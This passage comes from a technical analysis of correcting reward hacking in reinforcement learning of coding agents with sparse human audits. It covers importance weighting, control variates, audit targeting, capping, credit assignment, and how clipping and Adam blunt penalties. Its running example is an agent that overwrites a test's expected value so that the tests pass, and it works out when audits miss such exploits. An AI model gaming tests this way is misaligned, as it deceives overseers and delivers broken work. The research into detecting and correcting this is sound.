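| Weight, then subtract | +99.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 49.75 |
| Subtract, then weight | +50 | −50 | 0 | 25 |

Weighting first treats a rejected fix exactly like one that nobody looked at, so rejections carry no information of their own and the agent learns only from rare, enormous rewards. Subtracting first uses both verdicts and leaves unaudited episodes out of the update. The average squares are

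$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{p} - 2b\,\mathbb{E}[r] + b^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2]}{p}.$$

The gap widens as the agent improves. If the engineer would accept 90% of episodes and the baseline is 0.9, subtracting the baseline last gives an average square of 89.19, compared with 9 when subtracting it first.

Group-relative training uses the noisier option by default, because it computes the group's mean from rewards that have already been weighted. If one response in a group of eight has a weighted reward of 100 and the other seven have 0, the mean is 12.5 and every unaudited response gets an advantage of −12.5, even though its true reward was never observed. Using an acceptance rate estimated from earlier audits of similar prompts as the baseline avoids this. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because a wrong baseline adds noise but not bias. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026),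 in *ABC*, note that even the exact expected reward isn't always the best baseline and can occasionally increase the variance.

For the corrected cheap reward, subtracting the baseline before or after weighting gives the same result, because a constant subtracted from both $c$ and $r$ cancels in $r - c$, the only term the weight multiplies. Subtracting the baseline before weighting the true reward alone is equivalent to using the corrected estimate with the baseline as the cheap reward.

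### An exploit in one episode per thousand

When exploits are rare, the correction adds little variance, but all of it comes from infrequent, large changes to the score. If one episode in a thousand contains an exploit that the tests score as 1 and the engineer scores as 0, randomly choosing which episodes to audit at a 1% rate adds only $99 \times 0.001 = 0.099$ to the variance. An audit catches an exploit with probability $0.001 \times 0.01$, or once in 100,000 episodes on average, and changes that episode's score by −100, from 1 to −99.

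A run of 10,000 episodes contains about ten exploits and 100 audits. The true average correction is −0.001 per episode. If the exploit share stays constant, the run's estimate of this correction depends on how many exploits the engineers catch, as follows.

| Exploits caught in 10,000 episodes | Probability | Estimated average correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | −0.01 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | −0.02 or lower |

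Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average −0.001 over the possible audit draws, so the method is unbiased. But a laboratory that trains one model gets only one draw, and no single draw can produce that average. Nine runs in ten apply no correction, so they train on the same rewards as if the engineers had reviewed nothing. Most of the remaining runs apply a correction ten times too large.

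A typical run also shows no sign of the problem. Its audits catch no exploit, so every audited episode has $r - c = 0$. The correction's variance, estimated from the run's own data, is then zero too, which makes the estimate look perfectly precise. But a hundred randomly chosen episodes without an exploit are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an exploit share of up to about 3%, thirty times the true share in this example.

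How long a run must be follows from the expected number of catches, $n = Npq$. The estimated correction is proportional to the number of catches, which varies by about $\sqrt n$ around its mean, so its relative error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Npq}}.$$

Catching one exploit takes an average of 100,000 episodes and 1,000 audits, and still leaves an error as large as the correction. Reducing the error to 10% of the correction takes a hundred expected catches, which require ten million episodes and 100,000 audits. In real training, the exploit share would rise above 0.1% in the meantime, because each uncaught exploit makes the next more likely.

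When an audit finally catches an exploit, the penalty can also be too large for the training software to apply in full. In a batch of 256, an exploit with a score of −99 outweighs roughly 200 ordinary episodes with advantages of ±0.5, if their score vectors are about equally long. Training software commonly clips the gradient, capping its total length, as Li and colleagues do in both of their environments. If the caught exploit makes the gradient fifty times longer than the cap allows, only 2% of the penalty remains, along with 2% of the contribution from the other 255 episodes. Earlier batches reinforced uncaught exploits without this reduction, so clipping can bring back much of the bias that weighting had removed.

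### Control variates

A *control variate* is a second quantity that varies together with the one being estimated and whose average is already known. Let $X$ be the noisy estimate, $C$ the control variate and $\mu$ its known average. The combination

$$Z = X + \beta(C - \mu)$$

has the same mean as $X$ for any fixed $\beta$, because $C - \mu$ averages to zero. Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,C) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$, which is smallest at

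$$\beta^* = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Z) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

and $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $C$. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%. The sign is irrelevant, so a control variate that reliably moves the wrong way works as well as one that moves the right way.

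The corrected test reward is a control variate with $\beta = -1$. It takes the average test result over all episodes and uses the audited episodes to estimate how far the engineer's verdicts differ from the test results. Another value of $\beta$ is often better. Suppose that 60% of changes pass the tests, and that the engineer would accept half of those, which is close to METR's finding about passing changes, and none of the others. The tests and the engineer then disagree on 30% of changes, the same share that the engineer accepts, so the full correction is as noisy as using audited rewards alone. Giving the test result half weight, as in the partial correction with $\lambda = 0.5$ described earlier, lowers the mean squared disagreement from 0.3 to 0.15, which halves the variance from the random choice of episodes to audit.

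Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, tested the idea on simulated robots. The high-fidelity environment was a robot simulator with altered gravity or friction, and the low-fidelity one was the same simulator with its original physics. Each update could use only 100 high-fidelity samples, plus up to 100 times as many low-fidelity ones. To make the two kinds of episode correlate, the algorithm started them in the same state and used the same random numbers to choose actions in both. It then ran many more low-fidelity episodes to estimate $\mu$, and tracked $\beta^*$ with moving averages across updates.

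They compared this method with training on the expensive samples alone, using 20 random seeds in each of 15 settings. On two of the three robots, where cheap data helped or did no harm, the method gave statistically significant gains in all eight settings where gravity or friction was between half and twice its original value. None of the competing methods did so consistently. At fivefold changes, the correlation fell sharply and the advantage disappeared. On the third robot, where the cheap data tended to be misleading, the method performed about as well as training on the expensive samples alone under mild and moderate changes, but its final results became unstable at five times the original friction. Liu and colleagues say noise in the estimate of $\beta^*$ may be the cause. The gains also largely vanished once each update used more than 500 expensive samples.

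Liu and colleagues tested a misleading proxy reward by making it the exact negative of the true reward. An agent trained on the proxy alone learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. Using the same proxy data as a control variate gave substantially better performance than training on the true-reward samples alone, so a reward that is useless as a training target can still help reduce noise in the gradient.

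Audits have an advantage over this design because both rewards describe the same episode, so nobody has to construct the pairing. But the robot experiments contain nothing like a rare exploit, and a high correlation is misleading when exploits are rare. If half of all episodes are acceptable and one in a thousand is an exploit, the correlation between the test result and the verdict is 0.998. The control variate then removes 99.6% of the variance in the verdicts, and the remaining 0.4% comes from the exploits.

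Pan and colleagues apply control variates to language models. They train a second model to predict how each token of a response changes the expected reward, subtract those predictions from the observed reward, and add back their exact average effect on the gradient to avoid bias. In mathematics training, this method matched a version of group-relative training that omits the standard-deviation division, with far fewer updates, as few as 100. But they had first trained the second model on about 8.2 million scored responses, and every response in the experiment had a true reward. A laboratory that audits few responses would have to fit such a predictor to far less data.

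### Choosing which episodes to audit

Uniform audits spend most of the engineers' time on episodes where the tests were right. Let $D(x) = \mathbb{E}[(r-c)^2 \mid x]$ be the expected squared disagreement given everything visible before the audit, here written $x$: the prompt, the response and the test results. If trainers audit such an episode with probability $\pi(x)$, the noise from the audit draw is

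$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(x)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(x)} - 1\right)\right].$$

Raising $\pi(x)$ slightly reduces this at the rate $D(x)/\pi(x)^2$. If the rate were higher for one kind of episode than for another, moving audits from the second to the first would lower the total, so at the optimum it is the same everywhere. Hence

$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{D(x)}.$$

If an audit takes review time $k(x)$, the same argument per unit of time gives $\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{D(x)/k(x)}$. A change that takes four times as long to review should be audited at half the rate if $D(x)$ is the same.

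Suppose 10% of changes touch test files, and the tests and the engineer disagree on 4% of those changes and 0.04% of the rest. With an average audit rate of 1%, the rule audits 5.3% of the changes to test files and 0.53% of the others. The disagreement rates differ by a factor of 100, but the audit rates differ by a factor of only 10 because they are proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate. Compared with auditing all changes at 1%, the rule reduces the noise from the audit draw from 0.43 to 0.14.

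These savings depend on knowing where the disagreements are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows how the rule fails when a model underestimates its error on some cases, because those cases then get few audits and very large weights. In a demonstration on post-election survey data with a poorly trained model, auditing by estimated uncertainty was less precise than auditing at random. The paper's remedy is to mix the targeted probabilities with uniform ones, using the mixture that performs best under the worst plausible error in the estimates. The next table applies an equal mixture to the example above. Its last column swaps the two disagreement rates, as might happen if the agent found a new exploit outside the test files.

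| Audit rule (1% on average) | Noise if disagreements are where expected | Noise if the rates are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.43 | 3.57 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{D}$ | 0.14 | 6.80 |
| Equal mixture | 0.17 | 4.68 |

The mixture keeps most of the savings and avoids about two-thirds of the extra noise that a wrong forecast causes. Forecasts are likely to be wrong in reinforcement learning because the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

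The rule above minimises noise in the average reward. Minimising noise in the gradient instead requires multiplying $D(x)$ by $\lVert s \rVert^2$, so the best audit rate is also proportional to the length of the score vector. Li, Zrnic and Candès obtain a similar factor for regression coefficients, where a case's priority depends on both the likely error and how strongly the case moves the coefficient. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the weighted estimates to *U*-statistics, which average over pairs or larger sets of observations.

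How many episodes to audit overall is also a question of cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, minimise the error of an estimated average rating for a fixed total budget. If an episode with its cheap reward costs $k_e$ and an audit costs $k_a$, the best uniform audit rate is

$$p^* = \sqrt{\frac{k_e}{k_a}\cdot\frac{D}{\mathrm{Var}(r) - D}},$$

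where $D$ is now the mean squared disagreement over all episodes. Once $D$ comes close to $\mathrm{Var}(r)$, the cheap reward is not worth using and the best rate is 1. With an audit a thousand times as expensive as an episode, and an engineer who accepts half of all changes, the formula gives a rate of 2.6% if the two rewards disagree on 10% of episodes and 0.2% if they disagree on 0.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best rate for each kind of input. It follows the square-root rule up to a threshold of expected disagreement, above which every case goes to the expensive rater.

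Their formula is sound for measuring an average, but relying on it to catch new exploits is dangerous because it gives a lower audit rate when disagreements are rarer. At an audit rate of 0.2%, engineers would catch an exploit present in 0.1% of episodes only once in 500,000 episodes on average.

Targeted audits have nevertheless reduced the damage from noise in language-model training. The group-level correction from the previous section has variance

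$$\frac{1-p_g}{p_g}\left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{cheap}}\right)^2.$$

In the earlier group of four exploits and four failures, audited with probability 0.28, each response's advantage has a standard deviation of 3.0 around a target of only ±0.94. Li and colleagues compared uniform audit probabilities with probabilities chosen to reduce this variance, at the same expected budget. In a single training run, the variance-reducing probabilities led to a score 6.8 percentage points higher on held-out problems. However, choosing them required first checking 5,250 responses with the expensive evaluation, and the training budget of 1,498 does not include those checks.

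Their probabilities fell as the number of passing responses in a group rose. One reason follows from the cost-adjusted rule. If all $k$ passes in a group are exploits and the penalty exactly reverses the advantages, the squared changes add up to the same total whatever $k$ is. The audit takes $k$ reviews, so the best probability is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$. That need not hold when exploits cluster in groups with many passes. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, who proposed the group-level correction, audit such groups more often to reduce variance on software-engineering tasks. A rival rule with a different aim is to audit where an uncaught exploit would gain the most, which allows some bias.

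### Capping the weights

The remaining remedy is to cap the weights at a threshold $\omega$ and accept the bias. Ionides introduced this method in 2008, according to *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019). The original threshold was the average weight times the square root of the number of samples. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) says this rule greatly improves stability but makes the largest weights too small.

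If unaudited episodes count as zeros, the average weight is about 1. The Ionides threshold for a batch of 256 episodes is then about 16, which at a 1% audit rate cuts the weight of each audited episode from 100 to about 16. An exploit then earns 0.84 on average instead of 0. Over 10,000 episodes the threshold is 100 and no weights are cut, so the amount of bias depends on whether trainers apply the rule to each batch or to the whole run.

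The rare exploit shows how strongly the usual measure of accuracy favours capping. Mean squared error adds the squared bias to the variance. If the cap keeps a fraction $u = p\omega$ of the average correction, the mean squared error over $N$ episodes is approximately

$$q^2(1-u)^2 + \frac{q\,u^2}{pN},$$

which is smallest when

$$u = \frac{n}{1+n}, \qquad n = Npq.$$

With 0.1 expected catches in 10,000 episodes, the cap that minimizes mean squared error keeps only 9% of the correction, so exploits still receive an average reward of 0.91. The full, unbiased correction has ten times the mean squared error of no correction at all. Almost ignoring the audits therefore gives the most accurate single estimate from this run, but training that way continues to reward the exploit.

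A cap that minimises the error of one batch is too tight for a run of many updates. If the exploit share stays the same, the bias pushes in the same direction at every step, so its total effect grows with the number of steps, while the total effect of independent noise grows only with the square root of that number.

More elaborate methods don't help much here. Pareto smoothing fits a standard heavy-tailed distribution to the largest weights and replaces them with smoother values, usually with less bias than a plain cap (*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). Under uniform audits there is no tail to fit, because every weight is either 0 or $1/p$. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* defends capped weights in gradient estimates partly because the bias should fade as training succeeds. Its weights measure the mismatch between a model and its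 target, so they become more even as the model improves. Audit weights stay at $1/p$ however good the agent becomes, so a fixed cap removes the same fraction of every correction as long as the audit rate doesn't change.

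## Assigning credit for rare, large penalties

Suppose the coding agent works on a bug for 200 steps, each a single command or edit. At step 37 it overwrites the value that the test checks against, but the other steps are ordinary work. The tests pass. The episode had a 1% chance of an audit, and an engineer reviews it and rejects the change. The correction $(r-c)/p$ is then −100, and the trainer must use that one number to adjust the probabilities of 200 actions.

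### One penalty for 200 actions

The correction adds

$$-100\sum_{t=1}^{200}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

to the gradient, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that happened before it. All 200 actions get the same −100, although 199 of them did nothing wrong. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, describe the same problem in mathematics training, where a filler phrase such as "Let me think" gets the same update as the calculation that decides the answer.

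The penalty's effect on actions that didn't cause it cancels only on average. Suppose that at step 120 the agent picks one of two equally good search commands, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and that one parameter sets the log-odds of A. The score for this parameter is +0.2 when the agent picks A and −0.8 when it picks B. A caught episode with A therefore pushes the parameter by −20, and one with B pushes it by +80. The average is $0.8\times(-20)+0.2\times 80=0$, as it should be, since the choice had no influence on the penalty. But the standard deviation is 40, and any single catch moves the parameter even though neither command is better.

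We can roughly estimate the number of catches needed by assuming that all 200 actions have score vectors of equal length in unrelated directions. Averaging over $n$ caught episodes leaves the push against the exploit unchanged and shrinks the squared length of the part from the 199 innocent actions to $199/n$ times that of the exploit's part. The two are equal after about 200 catches, which takes 20 million episodes if one episode in a thousand contains the exploit. A rare exploit has a longer score vector than a routine command, which lowers the figure. But a language model is almost never in exactly the same situation twice, so the cancelling has to come from similar situations that share parameters.

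### When the audit names the step

An engineer who rejects a change can often say where it went wrong. The trainer can then enter the −100 as a reward received at step 37 instead of at the end. A policy gradient only needs to weight each action by the rewards that arrive from that step onwards, because an action can't affect what came before it. The 163 actions after step 37 therefore no longer receive the penalty, while the first 37 still receive it in full. The estimate stays unbiased because the removed terms average zero. The number of catches in the calculation above falls from about 200 to 36.

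The argument holds only if nothing after step 37 could have changed the verdict. If the agent could have restored the original value at step 150 and gotten the engineer's approval, its failure to do so contributed to the penalty. Exempting the later actions from the penalty would remove the agent's incentive to repair the damage.

Naming a step that is too early does more harm than naming one that is too late. If the engineer names step 150, where the agent ran the falsified test, the exploit still gets its penalty and 113 innocent actions get one too, which only adds noise. If she names step 20, the exploit gets no penalty. An engineer who is unsure should name the latest plausible step.

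Penalising only step 37 can introduce bias. For example, the agent may have opened the test file at step 20 and found the value there. If that made the exploit more likely, the true gradient also lowers the probability of opening the file in that situation, an effect that a penalty on step 37 alone omits.

### What the optimizer does with a large penalty

After the penalty enters the gradient, the optimizer converts the gradient into a parameter change. Li and colleagues point out that gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers can reintroduce bias at this step.

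*Gradient-norm clipping*, the cap on a batch's gradient length from the previous section, can undo the effect of the audits. Suppose each batch has 256 episodes, including one exploit, and the engineers catch one exploit in a hundred. Ordinary advantages are ±0.5, and the score vectors are again equally long and in unrelated directions. In units of one score vector, an ordinary batch's gradient has length 8, and the cap is also 8. In the 99 batches without a catch, the exploit's advantage is +0.5, for a total of +49.5. In the remaining batch it is −99.5, which clipping reduces to about −8, while the other 255 episodes keep only 8% of their influence. The overall total is about +41.5 instead of −50, so training reinforces the exploit.

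*Ratio clipping*, which group-relative training takes from an earlier method called PPO, has a different effect. For an action with advantage $A$ it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent generated the episode. At the first step on a fresh batch $\rho=1$, and the full penalty goes through. If the trainer takes further steps on the same batch, the gradient for a penalised action vanishes once its probability has fallen by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, for example 20%. A penalty of −100 gets there in fewer steps than a penalty of −1, but the gradient vanishes at the same point.

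Most language-model training uses the Adam optimizer, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. For each parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients and another, $v$, of their squares:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \Delta\theta=\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If a single gradient $g$ arrives after a long run of zeros, then $m=(1-\beta_1)g$ and $\sqrt v=\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,|g|$. The size of $g$ cancels. With the default settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx 3.2$ learning rates, whether the penalty was −100 or −1,000,000. Because $m$ fades gradually, the parameter keeps moving afterwards, by about 32 learning rates in total, and this sum doesn't depend on $g$ either. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026)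 proves in a more general setting that Adam's summed updates stay bounded between gradients that arrive rarely.

In practice, the other episodes give a parameter a nonzero gradient. The next table shows how far a penalty moves a parameter in its first step, as a multiple of the learning rate, if the parameter's usual gradient has size 1.

| Size of the penalty's gradient | $\beta_2=0.999$ | $\beta_2=0.95$ |
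|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column is closer to current practice. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) lists LLaMA 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 among the models trained with $\beta_2=0.95$. At that setting, a gradient ten times the usual size already produces over 90% of the largest step any penalty can produce.

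Adam can reverse the direction of training. For example, a parameter that affects only the exploit might have a gradient of +0.5 in 99 of every 100 updates and −99.5 in the hundredth, when the exploit is caught. The mean is −0.5, so plain gradient steps would make the exploit rarer. With $\beta_2=0.999$, $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, hardly changes between catches, and the parameter moves away from the exploit by about 5 learning rates per hundred updates. With $\beta_2=0.95$, $v$ shrinks quickly after each catch, so the steps that favour the exploit grow again and the parameter moves about 4 learning rates towards the exploit. Noise from other episodes keeps $v$ from shrinking as far, which weakens this effect and can remove it.

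Rounding delays the remaining effect of the penalty. Miahi and Belilovsky measured five models during reinforcement learning and found that, in the rounded form the model computes with, about 99% of the weights stay the same from one update to the next. At their learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, a lone spike moves a parameter by about $1.8\times10^{-5}$ in total, but a typical weight of 0.01 must change by roughly $4\times10^{-5}$ to guarantee a different rounded value. The trainer's full-precision copy keeps the small changes, so they can take effect once later updates add to them.

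The gradient spike from a catch also disturbs later updates. In a simulation in *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Adam's running average of the gradient took about 50 steps to recover from one spike, and its running average of the squared gradient took more than 200. Setting such spikes to zero improved the pretraining of a small language model, so the paper's optimizer cuts spikes down to a threshold and regularly resets both averages. This makes sense when spikes are accidents, but a spike from an audit may be the only evidence against an exploit.

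The weight $1/p$ may therefore have no effect on the parameter updates. If a laboratory lowers its audit rate from 1% to 0.1% and raises the penalty from −100 to −1,000 to compensate, each catch produces almost the same update as before, but there are a tenth as many catches. Li and colleagues tried a heavier penalty, −11.5 instead of −2.5, in a coding run that audited a tenth of the passing responses. Exploits fell to 2.0% of responses after about 20 steps but were back up to 10.2% by the end of the 40-step run. That run also divided by the group's standard deviation, which by itself limits the effect of large penalties, so the result doesn't show how much the optimizer contributed.

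### Audits that return late

A careful review may take days, and by the time the verdict arrives the agent may have gone through hundreds of updates. The audited episode then comes from an older policy $\mu$, while the trainer needs the gradient for the current policy $\pi_\theta$. With $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at the current parameters,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r-c)\,s\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\rho\,(r-c)\,s\big],\qquad \rho=\prod_{t=1}^{200}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

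A late correction therefore needs the weight $\rho/p$ instead of $1/p$. If the episode has become twice as likely since the agent produced it, the −100 becomes −200, and if it has become half as likely, the −100 becomes −50. This reweighting works only if the old policy could have produced everything the new one does, so old audits contain no information about an exploit that appeared later.

The two weights multiply, and so does their noise. The correction's average square is

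$$\frac1p\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho^2(r-c)^2\big],$$

which is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho^2]$ times its value for a prompt audit if $\rho$ is unrelated to the disagreement between the two rewards. Suppose each step's ratio varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 10%. Over 200 steps, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho^2]=1.01^{200}\approx 7.3$, and late audits at a rate of 1% are as noisy as prompt audits at 0.14%. With a standard deviation of 5% the factor is 1.6, and with 20% it is about 2,550. Naming the step helps here too. If step 37 settled the penalty, only the first 37 ratios matter, and the factor of 7.3 falls to 1.4.

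The denominator has to be the probability the agent gave each action at the time it acted. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores this probability with the episode because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse the usual response to large ratios, which is to cap them. Capping controls the noise but introduces bias, and the delay then harms training through that bias. They also note that standard ratio clipping leaves arbitrarily large ratios in place when the advantage is negative. A late penalty on an exploit that has spread in the meantime combines a large ratio with a negative advantage, so clipping reduces neither its weight nor its noise. Their method caps the average ratio of a group instead of each response's ratio. Its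 bias vanishes as groups grow, and among the methods that stayed stable, it performed best at long delays on reasoning problems.

Trainers could instead hold back every episode until its group's audits are finished, but then all of the data would be old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that training on older data slows early learning. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that the largest stable learning rate falls roughly in proportion to the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates the data.

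Small delays may be harmless. In *DORA* (2026), responses from a policy one version old passed 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for responses from the current policy, but the gap vanished when problems were matched for difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so more of their responses are out of date when they arrive. Audits can have the same selection effect. If convoluted exploits take longest to review, discarding late verdicts biases the correction just as abandoning difficult reviews does.

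### Critics and redistributed returns

A *critic* is a second model that uses everything the agent has done so far to predict the reward still to come. If its prediction of the true reward drops from 0.6 to 0 when the agent overwrites the test value at step 37, the drop marks that step as the cause of the loss, even if nobody audits the episode.

Subtracting the critic's prediction as a baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased however poor the critic is, but removes little of the audit noise. The critic can't predict which episodes the engineers will audit, so a harmless action after the exploit still gets −99 in 1% of cases and +1 in the rest. Replacing the later rewards with the prediction removes that noise, but the critic's errors can then bias the update. With one catch per 100,000 episodes, the critic has very few examples of the exploit to learn from.

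*Return redistribution* moves an episode's reward to the steps that seem responsible for it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence so far and credits each step with its contribution to the prediction. In the Atari game Bowling, where the reward arrives only at the end of a turn of more than 200 frames, this method identified the actions that steered the ball into the pins. But the agent hits pins constantly during training, which gives the network many examples to learn from. An agent may be caught using an exploit only once in a whole run, so the network may have just one example of the penalty.

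Redistribution leaves the gradient unbiased if the redistributed rewards add up to the real return and each depends only on events up to its own step. Any gap between the predicted and actual return must therefore be added at the last step. The simplest scheme, which spreads the return evenly over the steps, breaks the second condition. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists this scheme among the existing methods. In the 200-step episode, each step would get −0.5. If each action is credited only with the rewards from its own step onwards, the exploit at step 37 would receive −82, while the same exploit at step 190 would receive only −5.5.

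### Rerunning the episode with different actions

Another way to assign blame is to change an action, rerun the rest of the episode and see whether the outcome changes. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace a random subset of an episode's actions with fresh draws from the policy and compare the new return with the old. Each action's credit is its average effect over many such subsets. They prove that these credits give the same expected gradient as the full return. If only one of 200 actions determines the outcome, the other 199 get zero credit, and under their assumptions the gradient's variance can fall by a factor of up to 200. Using a critic to shorten the reruns reintroduces some bias.

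The method was tested in small artificial environments. In one, an agent takes 100 actions, of which only the first and sometimes the last matter. Without noise, several older methods did as well or better, but with strong noise on every reward, the new method beat all ten alternatives. In another, the agent had to get a chain of up to 25 actions right, and every run began with one successful episode in memory. Only the new method worked on chains longer than 10, and only if it also replayed the stored episodes with the largest credits more often. It needed fewer episodes there than the other methods, but not less simulation overall, because it used 16 reruns per episode.

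Sixteen reruns would need sixteen more audits, because the tests would pass an exploit in a rerun just as they passed the original. The engineer would have less to review if she could write an automatic check for the one exploit she has just found, such as checking whether the test value changed.

Several methods for language models look for the decisive step with less computation. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model identifies the faulty step in a failed solution, returns to it and writes several new continuations. This outperformed standard group-relative training and resets to random steps on reasoning benchmarks. After an audit, the engineer could identify the step instead of leaving this to the model. However, resets bias the gradient estimate, because they make training visit some situations more often than the agent would. *Re-feeding Is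 Not Replaying* (2026) adds that giving a model the same text again doesn't restore exactly the same internal state, since rounding errors depend on how the hardware groups its calculations.

Khandoga and colleagues assign credit without reruns. They mask one span of reasoning at a time, measure how much the probability of the answer drops, and give more weight to the influential spans. This improved results on grade-school mathematics for three models, and reversing the weights made results worse. However, weights that depend on the words the model chose generally bias the gradient, and a span that influences the answer may not be the one that broke the rules.

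### Replaying catches and oversampling exploits

A trainer can store a caught episode and replay it. Replaying it ten times at full weight would count the penalty ten times, so each replay needs a smaller weight, along with the ratio $\rho$ to correct for policy changes since the episode was recorded. Li, Lee and Bareinboim weight replayed episodes by the inverse of their sampling probability, but they phase this correction in during training, so only the later updates get the full correction.

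Replaying the correction in small portions also avoids much of the loss from clipping. In the earlier batch of 256, clipping shrank one correction of −100 to about −8. Spreading it over 20 batches at −5 each preserves about −85 in total if $\rho$ stays close to 1. Replay doesn't improve credit assignment, because the actions in that episode that didn't cause the penalty are still penalized, also in portions.

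Simulating the rare event more often helps more. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, raised the probability of a rare event in a simulator from $\varepsilon$ to $\hat\varepsilon$ and weighted each occurrence by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ and each non-occurrence by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$. They proved that the resulting value estimates converge to the correct values. They also simulated a telephone and data network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm learned to simulate a failure of each link about every 54 days, and its estimates settled quickly, while the standard method's stayed noisy for much longer. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights to learn a policy for edge computing, where servers sometimes fail.

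Exploits, unlike link failures, depend on what the agent does, so making them more frequent requires changing the behaviour rather than a simulator setting. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a second policy to produce failures and reweights the results. On a control task, this method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than several others.

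With a language model, trainers could run a tenth of the episodes with an added instruction to use a known exploit. If $\nu$ is the policy under that instruction, every episode gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{0.9\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+0.1\,\nu(y\mid x)},$$

which keeps the estimate unbiased and can never exceed 1.11. An exploit that normally occurs in one episode per thousand would then occur in about one in ten, with an average weight of about 0.01. At a 1% audit rate, the engineers would catch one per thousand episodes instead of one per 100,000, and each catch would bring an average correction of −1 instead of −100. Clipping and Adam would leave corrections of that size largely intact. The gain depends on instructed exploits resembling spontaneous ones, because otherwise a few episodes carry most of the weight. It also extends only to exploits that someone has already found.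 A new one keeps its natural frequency, and its first catch still arrives as a single correction of about −111.

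## Whether an exploit spreads before an audit catches it

An exploit is rare when the agent first discovers it, and ordinary training on the tests makes it more common. But the more often the agent uses it, the more often it appears in audited episodes. Under a few simplifying assumptions, a short calculation gives the odds that the exploit becomes common before an audit catches it.

### Growth against detection

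Suppose the agent produces $N$ episodes per training step. Engineers audit each one independently with probability $p$, always recognise the exploit when they see it, and report the result immediately. Until the first catch, the log-odds of the exploit's share $q$, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, rise by a fixed amount $\Delta$ per step. At $\Delta=0.1$, a rare exploit doubles its share about every seven steps.

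The share then grows at the rate $\Delta q(1-q)$, so a small increase $dq$ takes $dq/(\Delta q(1-q))$ steps. In each step, audits catch $Npq$ exploits on average. Over the whole increase, the expected number of catches is

$$Npq\cdot\frac{dq}{\Delta\,q(1-q)}=\frac{Np}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{dq}{1-q}.$$

The factor $q$ cancels. A rarer exploit appears in fewer audits per step, but it also needs more steps to gain the same number of percentage points. Adding up the catches from a starting share $q_0$ to a share $q$ gives $\frac{Np}{\Delta}\ln\frac{1-q_0}{1-q}$, and the chance of no catch at all is the exponential of minus that number:

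$$\Pr(\text{reaches } q \text{ uncaught})=\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right)^{Np/\Delta}.$$

The table works through two cases with $q_0$ near zero.

| | Slow growth, many audits | Fast growth, few audits |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per step, $N$ | 1,000 | 256 |
| Audit rate, $p$ | 1% | 0.1% |
| Growth per step, $\Delta$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Exponent, $Np/\Delta$ | 100 | 0.512 |
| Chance of spreading uncaught | 0.6% to reach 5% | 31% to reach 90% |
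| Median share at the first catch | 0.7% | 74% |

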